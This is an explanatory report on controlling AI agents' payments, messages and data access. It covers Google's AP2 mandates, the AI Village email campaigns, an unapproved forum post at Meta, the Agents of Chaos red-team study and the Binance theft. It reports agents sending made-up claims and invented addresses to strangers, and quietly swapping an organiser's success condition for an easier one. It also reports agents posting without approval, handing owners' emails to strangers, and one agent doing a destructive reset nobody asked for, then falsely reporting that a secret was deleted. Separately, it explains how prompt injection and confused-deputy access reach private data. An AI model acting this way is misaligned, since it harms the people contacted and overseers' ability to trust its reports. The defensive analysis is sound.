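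OpenAI's solution is to limit the agent's authority to its task and to require independent approval for new commitments. A company could do this with a gateway that holds the card details and releases them only when a purchase matches an existing order. The agent could then pay for a delivery of paper that somebody had ordered, but a person would have to approve the renewal because it has no matching order. Whoever sets up the gateway needs to know which purchases count as new commitments and who may approve them. A written purchasing policy can set out both, though it would not have stopped the card payment.

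### How Google's payment protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for signing in securely. AP2 lets merchants check what an agent may buy and how much it may spend. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary software to carry out all the checks.

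The protocol relies on signed permissions called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. A digital signature shows who approved a mandate and reveals any later change to it. Suppose an employee wants an agent to buy printer toner overnight:

1. The agent turns the request into conditions: one cartridge, either of two named products, from one of three merchants, for no more than $200.
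2. An app that contains no language model displays the conditions. The employee confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the app signs both mandates. The mandates identify the agent's own signing key, so another program cannot use them.
3. The agent finds a cartridge for $180 and fills a cart. The merchant signs a description of the cart and its price.
4. The agent signs a second pair of mandates, for this exact cart. It sends the two payment mandates, the employee's and its own, to the provider of the payment credential, such as a digital wallet. The provider, sometimes with the card network, checks the signatures and confirms that the amount and the merchant meet the employee's conditions. It then issues a token for this payment.
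5. The agent gives the merchant the token and the two checkout mandates. The merchant checks that the employee permitted these items and that the cart has not changed.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this cart and processes it. The merchant and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

If the employee is present at the time of purchase, they see the finished cart and sign for it directly. AP2's *Flow Examples* also allows a merchant that cannot verify one of the conditions to send the purchase back to the employee for approval.

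A hash, a short code calculated from the merchant's description of the cart, links the payment to that cart. The hash changes if anybody alters the description, so an agent with permission to pay for toner cannot use the same payment token for a laptop.

AP2 could have stopped the subscription renewal. If the employee had signed a mandate that listed only toner, the document-signing company would have had to refuse the order. But an employee who does not want to be interrupted might sign a mandate that allows any purchase up to $500 from that vendor, which would include the renewal. AP2 has conditions for items, merchants, amounts, dates and how often an agent may pay, but none for the length of a contract. Developers can add new types of condition, and a merchant that does not recognise one must treat it as unmet.

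The employee's signature shows that they approved the conditions, but it doesn't show that the company allows them to sign contracts.

AP2's protection against duplicate purchases is also weaker than its other checks. An agent could try to use one mandate to buy toner from two merchants. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent from presenting a mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. Wallet providers and card networks may refuse duplicates, but AP2 does not require them to. If they don't, the rule is only a written policy unless the agent's own software enforces it in code.

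### Records and disputes

After an AP2 purchase, the mandates and receipts show what the employee permitted, what the merchant offered, what the agent accepted and what the processor charged. An investigator can use the hash to match the order to the payment. The agent and the merchant may each hold the order records, while the wallet provider, the processor and the card network may hold the payment records. AP2 does not specify how long to keep these records or how to use them in a dispute.

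Aashis Luitel illustrates the problem in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A person asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one. The retailer's records show an order from the customer's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The agent may be using an access token that the customer approved weeks earlier, so the retailer has no reason to refuse the order.

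AP2 would help with the shirt if the retailer required a mandate, since the customer had not signed one for a purchase. The merchant's check can prevent some unapproved purchases, so the article's headline that Google's system is "no help when it buys something you didn't approve" is too strong. AP2 helps less when an agent stays within a mandate and still buys the wrong thing. The records do not determine who has to pay, but they would strengthen the customer's case if the merchant accepted an item that the mandate excluded, and the merchant's case if the mandate was too broad.

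The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time. It would also have the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology identify or develop standards for proving that a user has authorised an agent. Luitel points out that the bill does not expressly require records that connect a task to its outcome across different companies' systems.

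Mastercard has taken a similar approach to Google's. In March 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduced Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard developed with Google. The standard combines the customer's identity, their instructions and the result of the transaction in one record that is hard to alter, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Mastercard also wants merchants to reject payments from agents it has not verified. Its *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* describes payment tokens for agents, with controls on individual transactions.

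Ed McLaughlin, Mastercard's president and chief technology officer, also wants people to be able to intervene. He told Umoh, in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, that they could then refuse whatever a rogue agent attempted. This works if somebody sees the purchase before it goes through and notices the problem. Umoh gives the example of an agent that stays within its budget but books a non-refundable flight for the wrong date. A customer who glances at the price could easily approve it. The article does not settle who would be responsible for the ticket.

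### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

Under Mercury's terms, a business is responsible for how its agent uses a card, just as it is for an employee's purchases on a corporate card, though it can still dispute a charge through the normal process. If an outsider steals the card details, Mercury treats the case as ordinary fraud, but it does not count the company's own agent as an outsider. OpenAI's guide likewise holds whoever deployed the agent responsible for the outcome.

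US law gives a company limited protection when its agent makes a purchase the company did not want. The Truth in Lending Act treats a credit-card charge as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A company that deliberately gave its agent the card would have trouble arguing that the agent's charge was unauthorised, although Congress wrote the definition with people in mind. The purchase contract may also be binding, because nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms.

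Visa, Mastercard and American Express have all launched frameworks for agents' purchases. But Suresh, who leads this area at the payment company Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that who bears the loss in a dispute "remains largely undecided". PayPal says that under AP2, accountability lies with a real party such as the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and not with the agent. That still leaves open which of those parties bears the loss.

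American Express has gone furthest. It has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. How much this protects a company depends on what counts as erroneous. An agent that orders ten boxes instead of one has clearly made an error, but a vendor could argue that an unwanted subscription renewal was correct because the company was already using the service.

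A company can tell vendors in writing that its agents may pay invoices but may not accept new terms. The card issuer would still approve the $300, but a vendor that had received the notice would find it harder to hold the company to the contract, because apparent authority depends largely on what the company has led the vendor to believe.

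## The AI Village emails and control of outgoing messages

An email costs almost nothing to send, so a spending limit does little to slow an agent that writes to strangers. In late 2025 the agents in the AI Village emailed strangers on a large scale. The Village is a public experiment that the non-profit Sage runs and documents on its AI Digest website. Models from several developers each get a computer, internet access and a Google account with Gmail, and they share a group chat. The organisers set a goal, usually for a week or two, and then rarely intervene.

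### Three hundred emails

In October 2025 the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. They built a web page that tells people which benefits they may be able to claim. Reddit blocked their attempts to promote it, so on 28 October they turned to email. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), they contacted more than 50 organisations that day. By the next day they had received some automatic replies, several bounced messages and one polite refusal, from the charity Heifer International. They responded with follow-ups that stressed a "TODAY ONLY" deadline. In November they promoted a puzzle game, and AI Digest counted more than 120 emails in that campaign.

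Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents treated Heifer's refusal as proof that their tool was useful. They saved this to memory as something to mention in all future emails. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

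Tekofsky reviewed the year for AI Digest in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (February 2026). The Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, and most contained made-up claims. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. Sage published an account of these emails in November but still let the agents write to strangers.

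### Christmas Day

On 22 December Adam Binksmith, who co-created the Village, gave the agents a new goal, "do random acts of kindness". An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 thank-you emails on the first day and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. The agents checked that Gmail had displayed "Message sent" for each email and that it was in the Sent folder. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts but had only one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business in Canada. They had replaced Binksmith's condition with one that required no reply from recipients, and no software checked whether his condition was met.

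A Claude model wrote that summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors. There is better evidence for the best-known email, which Opus sent to Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) recovered the agents' own messages from data that the Village's website loads. On Christmas Day, Opus had already thanked Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, well-known designers of programming languages. It then found an address for Pike by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email address even if their profile hides it. Opus sent the email about six minutes later.

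Pike responded with an obscene post on Bluesky and wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. Van Rossum replied to the agents with one word, "Stop." Dan Abramov, another developer, asked Opus to tell the whole Village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'". AI Digest's summary dates these two replies to 18:10 on Christmas Day, 18 minutes before Opus emailed van Rossum. The agents probably read them on 26 December, because one agent described the complaints as support for a policy that Binksmith announced that day.

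### Whether the new instruction held

Binksmith set the policy by instructing the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first, and Sage added the instruction to their prompt. The agents stopped their email campaigns and began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead. Thirty-seven minutes after his first message, Binksmith extended the ban to comments and proposed code changes on GitHub. The agents had followed the first instruction exactly but had not applied the reason for it, since a programmer who resents an unsolicited email may also resent an unsolicited code change.

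Willison at first thought a prompt was a poor substitute for disabling the agents' accounts. He then realised that agents with full control of a computer could open a free webmail account elsewhere, so they would need some instruction even if their accounts were disabled. A general instruction can cover routes that nobody has thought to block.

AI Digest mentions no further mass emailing of strangers in its later logs. Kozobarich observed that rules against cold-contacting people made it harder for the agents to promote a charity fundraiser in April 2026. So the agents seem to have largely followed the instruction when sending email.

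Some other contacts are harder to judge. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* mentions that in February San Francisco's parks department had "responded" to the agents about a clean-up, so presumably an agent had written first. In March the organisers asked the agents to interact with AI agents outside the Village. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026) reports that within half an hour they had opened more than 20 issues (public requests or reports) on other people's GitHub projects. The new goal arguably permitted this, but it looks much like what Binksmith had banned in December.

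In early April, two of the agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026), promoted the fundraiser on the Effective Altruism Forum from accounts marked as bots. Much of the other promotion went to AI agents rather than to people's inboxes. Tekofsky (2026) found in *More capable AI, less money raised* that Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on one small blogging platform for agents.

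The logs are short summaries of many hours of work, so we can't tell from them whether agents sent a few stray emails. Sage has released the full transcripts to researchers, who could count the agents' first contacts with strangers before and after 26 December.

### The experiment and the people it reached

Binksmith defended the Village after the Pike email, saying that watching how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important" (quoted by Hawking in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*). Tekofsky makes the case more fully, arguing that standard tests measure narrow skills in controlled settings and may not show what an agent does when it gets stuck or has to deal with the public. In the Village, agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to a park for a live event, but they also invented partnerships with charities.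 Binksmith argued that learning such things requires giving agents some way to reach the real world.

He also thought the emails had wasted very little time. He is probably right about the total, since 157 people who each spend a minute on an email lose less than three hours between them. Willison objected that these people had nothing to do with the experiment. He expected the agents to make mistakes, but thought Sage should not have let them write to strangers without human review. In May 2026, Willison (2026) made the same argument about an agent that sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own orders. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* likewise warns that letting an agent interact with people unsupervised risks annoying or even harassing them.

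Recipients also lose more time as more people send such emails, even if each sender takes up only a minute. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, reports a sharp increase in promotional emails that an AI appears to have written individually for hundreds of recipients.

Willison has the better argument, because Sage could have learned much of this without delivering the emails. The drafts already contained the false claim about Heifer. Sage would have missed the replies, including the complaints from which the organisers learned that they had misjudged how people would react. But it could have studied reactions with volunteers, and its agents had already recruited 39 people for an experiment of their own. Sage has since moved towards Willison's position by requiring approval for first contact with people, and the Village has continued.

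### The forum post at Meta

An agent's unapproved message can also do harm inside a company. In March 2026 The Information reported that an agent had triggered a major security alert at Meta. A software engineer had used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse a technical question another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted an answer there without the engineer's approval.

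According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the answer was meant only for the engineer, and it was inaccurate. An employee followed it, and for almost two hours Meta employees could access company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

The agent published a wrong answer, and an employee exposed the data by acting on it. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled", and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Clayton also said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The employee knew from a footer that the answer came from a bot, and Clayton thought that the incident would have been prevented if the engineer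 had known more or made further checks.

Clayton is right that a colleague could have posted the same bad advice. Similarly, an engineer at Amazon followed an AI tool's inaccurate reading of an old wiki. But posting on the forum was also an action, and nobody had approved it. If the answer had gone only to the engineer who requested it, that engineer could have tested it first. "Rogue" may still be too strong a word for the agent, because The Verge doesn't mention any instruction against posting and says it is unclear whether the engineer had planned to publish the answer anyway.

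### Separate rights to draft and send

The most direct control is to let the agent write messages but not send them, using a gateway and an approval gate like those for the invoice reminders. The gateway should store the draft that the reviewer reads and send that copy, so the agent cannot change the wording after approval. This works only if the agent has no other way to send messages, such as the mailbox password, an open Gmail page or access to other mail services.

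The Village's approval system is weaker, because an agent that is refused permission to send a message still has its Gmail account and could send it anyway. On 14 April 2026 the organisers gave the agents a tool for requesting permission to contact people, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. A bug lost all the requests on the first day, and approvals were slow after that. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the agent submits the recipient and the content, and the organisers approve the message only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient, which the agents had often overestimated or ignored. If the organisers refuse, the agent is "prompted not to perform the outreach".

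Sage could enforce the refusals by taking Gmail away and sending approved messages itself. It would also have to block other ways of sending email, which is difficult when agents are allowed to install any program they like. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro spent several days in February 2026 trying to build its own email program, though there is no sign that it was trying to evade the rule. It failed for several reasons, including an organisation-wide policy that blocked it from creating a type of credential it wanted, whether or not it cooperated.

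Reviewing all 300 emails at two minutes each would have taken ten hours, but a reviewer could have rejected the whole campaign after reading five drafts. A reviewer who had not seen Heifer's actual reply might still have approved the claim about Heifer.

At Meta, separate rights for drafting and posting would have kept the answer off the forum until the engineer released it. The engineer might have spotted the error or approved the answer because it looked plausible. Approval would at least have made one person responsible for publishing it.

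### Limits on recipients and volume

A gateway with an approved-recipient list holds or refuses any message to anyone not on it. If the Village had allowed email only to people who had already written to the agents, its gateway would have stopped the first emails to the charities and the thank-you to Pike. It would also have stopped an agent from asking a venue for its prices. A person can handle such contacts instead. When the agents planned a public event in June 2026, a human organiser dealt with the venue, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026).

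Heifer and Abramov both wrote to the agents, so a list that admits anyone who has been in touch would let the agents email them again. A second list, of people who have asked not to hear from the agents, should therefore override it.

An approved-recipient list would not have stopped the post at Meta, because the forum's readers were all colleagues and any sensible list would have included them. To prevent the post, Meta would have needed to give the agent read-only access to the forum.

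Limits on volume are easy to enforce but still allow many unwanted messages. An agent limited to ten new recipients a day could send 140 unwanted emails in two weeks, or 100 if it ran only on weekdays, as the Village does. If the limit applied to each of the four Claude agents separately, they could have written to 400 people over those ten weekdays, more than they tried to reach. Pike would have received his email even with a limit of three a day, because he was the third person Opus thanked on Christmas Day. At Meta, a single post caused the incident.

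A limit gives people time to notice a bad campaign. On 28 October it would have cut the first wave from more than 50 organisations to ten, and the organisers could have checked the results before the next ten emails went out. A gateway could also suspend an agent when somebody replies "Stop" or when a fifth of its recent messages bounce, which would catch an agent that makes up addresses. The log of the charity campaign records only a few bounces, so the bounce rule might not have stopped those emails.

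### Content checks and disclosure

A content check examines the message itself. Simple software can find recognisable items such as passwords or account numbers, which helps prevent data leaks. Checking whether a claim is true takes a person or a model with access to the evidence. A checking model with access to Heifer's refusal could have caught the false endorsement, but without the refusal it would have had only the claim itself to go on. The email to Pike was polite and nobody seems to have complained that it was inaccurate, so a check for truth and courtesy would probably have passed it.

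A checker would have had to know the correct answer or test the advice to catch the bad answer at Meta. Recognising the subject of a post would be easier, so software could hold any post that recommends changing access to sensitive data until somebody responsible for that system has read it. Requiring a second person to approve the change itself would protect the data even if the advice came from a colleague or an old web page.

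Both agents disclosed that they were AI, though some of Luna's job applicants had to ask. The email to Pike named "Claude Opus 4.5 Model" as the sender and ended with a notice that he was interacting with an AI system. The notice didn't make the email welcome, and Pike was angry partly because a machine had thanked him. The email also named the AI Village and gave its web address, which helped people find out who was responsible. The model's name was less helpful, and Willison saw comments blaming Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. The organisation's name and a simple way to refuse further messages would have been more useful.

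At Meta, the employee knew that the answer came from a bot and followed it anyway. Disclosure also does not reduce the number of messages. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), Schneier published an email from an agent that introduced itself as "an autonomous Claude instance". The agent had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It listed three rules, which covered its operator's identity, forged documents and claiming to be human, but did not prohibit emailing strangers.

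### A record of each message

A useful record includes the exact text, the recipient, where the agent got the address, who approved the message and any reply. The Village's transcripts contained enough of this for Willison to trace the Pike email from the search for an address to the click on "Send". The Village's organisers could use the same transcripts to find everyone who received the false claim about Heifer and send them a correction.

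For a forum post, the record should also show who has opened it. If Meta had found the error before anyone acted on the advice, it could have used that record to warn employees who had already read the post. Deleting the post would not have warned them.

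## Data exposed through agents: the Agents of Chaos study and the Binance theft

An agent that answers strangers can give away private information. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 in which agents gave their owners' emails to people who had no right to them. One agent also reported deleting a secret that was still in the mailbox. In October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after using one of the company's own AI tools to get into more of its computers.

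### Six agents and twenty researchers

The study's lead researchers, at Northeastern University in the United States, set up six agents with OpenClaw, the open-source agent software. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the researchers' personal files. It had an email account and access to Discord, a chat service where its owner and other people could write to it. It could run any command on its machine, in some cases with administrator rights. It could also edit all its own files, including those containing its instructions, so it could change or delete its owner's rules.

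Shapira and colleagues encouraged the twenty AI researchers who took part to try to break the agents. "Agents of Chaos" reports at least ten significant security breaches, presents eleven case studies as representative, and describes some attacks that failed. Shapira and colleagues looked for problems that arise when a model has tools, memory, ways to communicate and authority to act for someone. They left out ordinary model errors, such as invented facts, unless these affected users' safety or privacy.

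The cases show what can happen but not how often. The researchers also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting an agent serve several users or giving untrusted people direct access to its chat channels. That is a fair objection to the study, but companies do put agents where many people can write to them, as Anthropic did with its shopkeeper on Slack. OpenClaw's advice is also only a written policy, and the researchers were still able to connect Discord.

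### What the agents gave away

The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, as long as the requests did not look harmful. One agent, Ash, gave a researcher the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine unrelated emails. When the same researcher asked another agent, Doug, for a meeting with its owner, Doug treated the request as suspicious and refused to arrange it, but revealed the owner's private email address during the exchange.

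The researchers gave a third agent, Jarvis, a fictional owner whose emails contained his social security number, bank account number and medical details. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number, but when a researcher asked for the emails, it disclosed them all unredacted. A content check that looks for recognisable numbers would have missed the medical details.

The mail service checked only the agent's credential, not which Discord user had asked for the emails. Only the model's judgement of each request protected the mailbox, and that judgement depended heavily on how the request was worded.

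### A deletion that left the email in place

A researcher who did not own Ash gave it a made-up password to keep secret, and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup. After she approved this twice, Ash did the reset and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, because the reset had removed only the software and settings on Ash's own machine. Ash could not use email again until its owner set it up by hand.

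The owner, who had not asked for any of this, lost a working email setup because the agent treated another person's approval as sufficient. The deletion that was supposed to justify the loss had not happened. The next day, Ash drew more attention to the secret by publishing a long account of the episode on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

An agent's statement that it has deleted something is unreliable, as were the notes in which Andon Labs' Vendo recorded purchases it had never made. It is better to search the mail server for the message afterwards, preferably with a separate program, and store the result in the audit log. OpenClaw agents also keep daily logs and long-term notes in files, so a password deleted from the mailbox may remain there. A company that has to assure a customer that it has erased their data needs to search those files and its backups too.

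### Whose permissions count

Many companies connect an internal assistant to their files through a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. The account often needs access to every department's files so that the assistant can be useful to everyone. An employee who cannot open the payroll file can then ask the assistant about it, and the file service will release the file because the service account is allowed to read it. Anyone who can write to the assistant effectively has the assistant's access. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The same thing happens if a manager gives an agent her access and adds it to the team's chat.

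Suppose an assistant can read three files. File A is a project timetable, file B lists salaries, and file C is a plan to close the Leeds office. Priya, who works on the project, may read only A. She asks the assistant whether the project will finish on time. With all three files in its input, the model might answer that a delay is likely because the Leeds team is leaving in March. Priya would then know about the closure, even though the answer quoted nothing from C.

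A safe answer uses only what both the agent and Priya may read. The agent may read {A, B, C} and Priya may read {A}, so the overlap is {A}. If Priya could also read a file D that the company had blocked the agent from reading, the overlap would still be {A}.

The assistant should use only what everyone who will see the answer may read. If Priya's manager may read A and B but asks a question in a channel that Priya follows, the assistant should again use only A, because Priya may not read B. At Meta, too, an agent's answer reached people besides the engineer who had requested it.

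The file service has to apply this rule before any text reaches the model. If the harness loads all three files and the company only instructs the model not to discuss B and C with Priya, the company is relying on the model to follow that instruction. To enforce the rule, the harness sends proof of Priya's identity along with the agent's own credential, and the service releases a file only if both Priya and the agent may open it. The proof should come from the company's sign-in system because a display name can be copied, as Andon Labs learned when pranksters copied an employee's Slack profile.

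The assistant's memory can bypass the check. If the assistant uses B to answer the finance director on Monday and saves a note, Priya might get salary figures from that note on Tuesday. Notes therefore need permissions too, and only people who may read both A and B should get information from a note based on both.

Agents make existing permission mistakes a bigger problem. If someone has accidentally opened the salary file to the whole company, the check will let Priya's question through. Before, she had to know that the file existed and where to find it, but now she only has to ask. An agent that works overnight may have nobody asking it anything, so it needs its own account, limited to the files for that job.

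### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Checking a user's permissions offers little protection when that user is allowed to read almost everything. A finance director's agent is allowed to open the payroll, and it may also read email from outside the company. If a prompt injection in one of those emails leads the model to request the payroll, the request will have the director's permissions and pass the check.

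The danger comes from combining private data, content that outsiders can write, and a way to send information out, a combination Willison has called the "lethal trifecta". Without private data, a manipulated agent can send spam but has no secrets to reveal. Without outside content, it may email the payroll to the wrong person by mistake, but a stranger cannot steer it into doing so. If it cannot send anything out, the payroll stays in the company, though a malicious email may still distort the summary that the director reads.

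If an agent has all three, an outsider may be able to obtain data without stealing a credential, because the agent has permission for every step. Jarvis could read its owner's mailbox, received messages from strangers and could reply to them. The researcher could ask Jarvis for data directly, so he didn't need to hide instructions in a document.

OpenAI's guide gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply can stop a bad one, but by then the agent has read sensitive records. It may be able to disclose them by another permitted route, such as a web search, because the search terms leave the company. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what the agent can read and what it can send.

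The most effective step for the company in this example is to give the agent only the record of the customer whose case it is handling. If that customer's message contains malicious instructions, the only customer record the agent can give away is the sender's own. In effect, the agent works with the permissions of the customer who is asking.

Some agents need more data than that, for example to find out how many customers have reported the same fault. A gateway can limit where these agents send data. It could allow replies only to the address on file for the case, and web requests only to a short list of sites. An outsider could not then have the records sent to an address of their choice. The agent could still include one customer's details in a reply to another, so limiting destinations works best when the agent's access to data is also limited. The list of sites also needs care, because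 the agent could leak records through any site where it can post publicly.

The gateway could separate the finance director's tasks by blocking her agent's access to the payroll once it has opened an email from outside. The agent would regain access only when she starts a new task with none of the earlier text in it. The drawback is that she may have to look up the figure herself when she needs payroll data to answer a supplier's question.

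### The Binance theft

The theft took place on 29 October 2026. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, estimated the loss at about $6.3 billion and said that an attacker might have used an engineer's compromised laptop. It did not mention an AI tool, but a longer report on 3 November did. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, quotes Binance's list of the attackers' techniques, which includes fake job interviews, malicious downloads and "compromised internal AI tooling".

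The attack had begun in June, when an engineer on Binance's cryptocurrency wallet team downloaded infected software. Binance noticed and replaced his computer and credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, a second engineer installed malware during what he thought was a job application. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool on 20 October to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to send transfers through Binance's signing service, which authorises payments.

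The first transfers, worth almost $400 million, alerted Binance, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left while it was investigating. The total reached $6.34 billion. Greig reports that Binance lost time because it had to work out during the attack how to revoke access. Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, and Binance promised to cover customers' losses. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied involvement.

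Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element in the attack. The attackers relied on familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused credentials, and on a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal thinks people have focused for years on attackers' own AI and too little on how attackers can use their victims' AI.

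He is probably right about the novelty, but the tool may not have been the main cause. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached his colleagues some other way. The overly broad deployment permission led more directly to the theft, and a company could have the same weakness without using any AI.

Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, emphasises a different AI tool, a popular coding assistant that an engineer was trying to install in June when they downloaded infected software. The headline goes too far, because the malware was in a tampered copy of another program, and an engineer looking for ordinary software could have fallen for the same trick. Binance also dealt with that infection, and the attackers had to start again with someone else.

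It is still unclear what the internal tool was for, whether it was an agent that could act by itself, and how much it helped the attackers. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* reports that Binance called its account a first report, with the investigation continuing and an independent review to follow. Binance is also withholding some technical details so that other attackers cannot use them.

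Other companies would benefit most from knowing whose permissions the tool had. If it used those of the engineer whose computer the attackers controlled, it may have saved them time without giving them any new access, and the remedy would be to narrow the engineer's role. If it used a powerful service account, it could have given the attackers access to systems that the engineer could not reach. Checking the engineer's permissions as well would then have helped, although such a check cannot tell an engineer from someone who has taken over his computer. "Compromised" could also mean that the attackers altered the tool, which may then have acted with the permissions of whoever used it next.

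Binance says it has rebuilt or replaced the affected systems, tightened controls on devices and on its wallet service, and expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. Greig mentions no new limit on what the company's internal AI tools can access.

### What tight access costs

An assistant that leaves out files will sometimes give worse answers. If Priya's assistant reads only the timetable, it may tell her the project is on schedule, and she may make plans around a team that is about to leave. It cannot explain the problem without revealing the closure, and even saying that it left out a relevant file would tell her there is something to find. Ash made a similar mistake when it revealed that it was keeping a secret, which led to the request to delete the email. A company can avoid this by attaching the same notice to every answer, stating that the answer covers only files the reader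 may open.

People also have to review requests for more access. If 200 employees each make one request a week and each request takes ten minutes to review, file owners spend about 33 hours a week on them. An owner in a hurry may grant access to a whole folder when the employee needed one document, and nobody may remember to withdraw it. If the owner grants access to a single file for one day, nobody has to remember to withdraw it, but someone still has to decide whether to grant it.

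Employees who find the approved assistant too limited may turn to unapproved tools. An analyst who cannot get it to read a sales report might paste the report into a personal chatbot account, leaving the company with no record of what was shared. A handbook can forbid this, and software can block well-known chatbot sites on company laptops, but the analyst may still use a phone. A slightly more permissive assistant that logs its use could expose less data overall than a very strict one that people avoid.

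The same applies to software that engineers install. It is unclear whether Binance had approved the coding assistant that its engineer wanted in June, or offered a safe way to install it. Engineers have less reason to search the web for popular tools if their employer provides checked copies. Segal also recommends running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, which contains an infection even if nobody notices it.

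Segal also thinks every company should promise in advance, in a written policy, not to punish anyone who reports running a malicious file. An engineer who runs one during a job interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting that he was looking for another job on a company laptop. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance. The same promise could cover an analyst who has pasted customer data into the wrong chatbot. Software cannot make people report these mistakes, and the sooner they do, the sooner the company can revoke a stolen credential or warn the customers affected.

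## OpenAI's guide for companies: agent identity, logs and shutdown

During the theft, money kept leaving while Binance worked out how to revoke access. OpenAI's August 2026 guide describes a way of granting access that records whose authority an agent is using and makes that authority easier to withdraw. OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits if companies believe they can deploy them safely, and the guide contains no measurements of how well the design works. But most of the advice extends established security practice, and Uber has built a system with many of the same parts. The guide is a written policy, so it doesn't limit agents until a company's engineers build what it recommends.

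### One task from request to expiry

OpenAI advises companies to give agents their own identities instead of treating them as employees. At Amazon, the agent Kiro worked with an engineer's role, so the access system could not distinguish it from the engineer. A name such as "billing agent" is not enough, because a company may run twenty copies of the same agent for different people, some with newer software than others. OpenAI therefore identifies an agent by combining records of its software components, the running program (its runtime), the task, and often the session.

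Suppose Dana, an accounts manager, asks the billing agent to refund a customer who was charged €420 twice. She has signed in through the company's usual system, which establishes who is asking. The agent's runtime proves its own identity with a separate credential. A token service then issues a credential for this task, called a task token. The token records that Dana started the task, which copy of the agent is doing it, and that the agent may read this customer's invoices and credit up to €500 within the next half hour.

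The task token does not give access to the billing system, so the harness has to exchange it for narrower credentials, one for each kind of access. The first credential only allows reading this customer's invoices and expires after five minutes. The agent finds the duplicate and proposes a credit note for €420. Company rules require a second person's approval above €250, so the token service waits for Dana's colleague Omar to approve the amount and the customer. It then issues a credential for one credit note of that amount. The harness keeps all these credentials out of the model's input, so the model cannot repeat them in a message.

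The billing system itself checks that the credential is genuine, current, meant for the billing system and valid for this credit note before it changes anything. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to whatever they protect. A check in the harness would not stop a request that reached the billing system by another route. When the task ends, its credentials expire, and the agent needs a new task before it can credit anyone else. The token in the PocketOS deletion had none of these limits.

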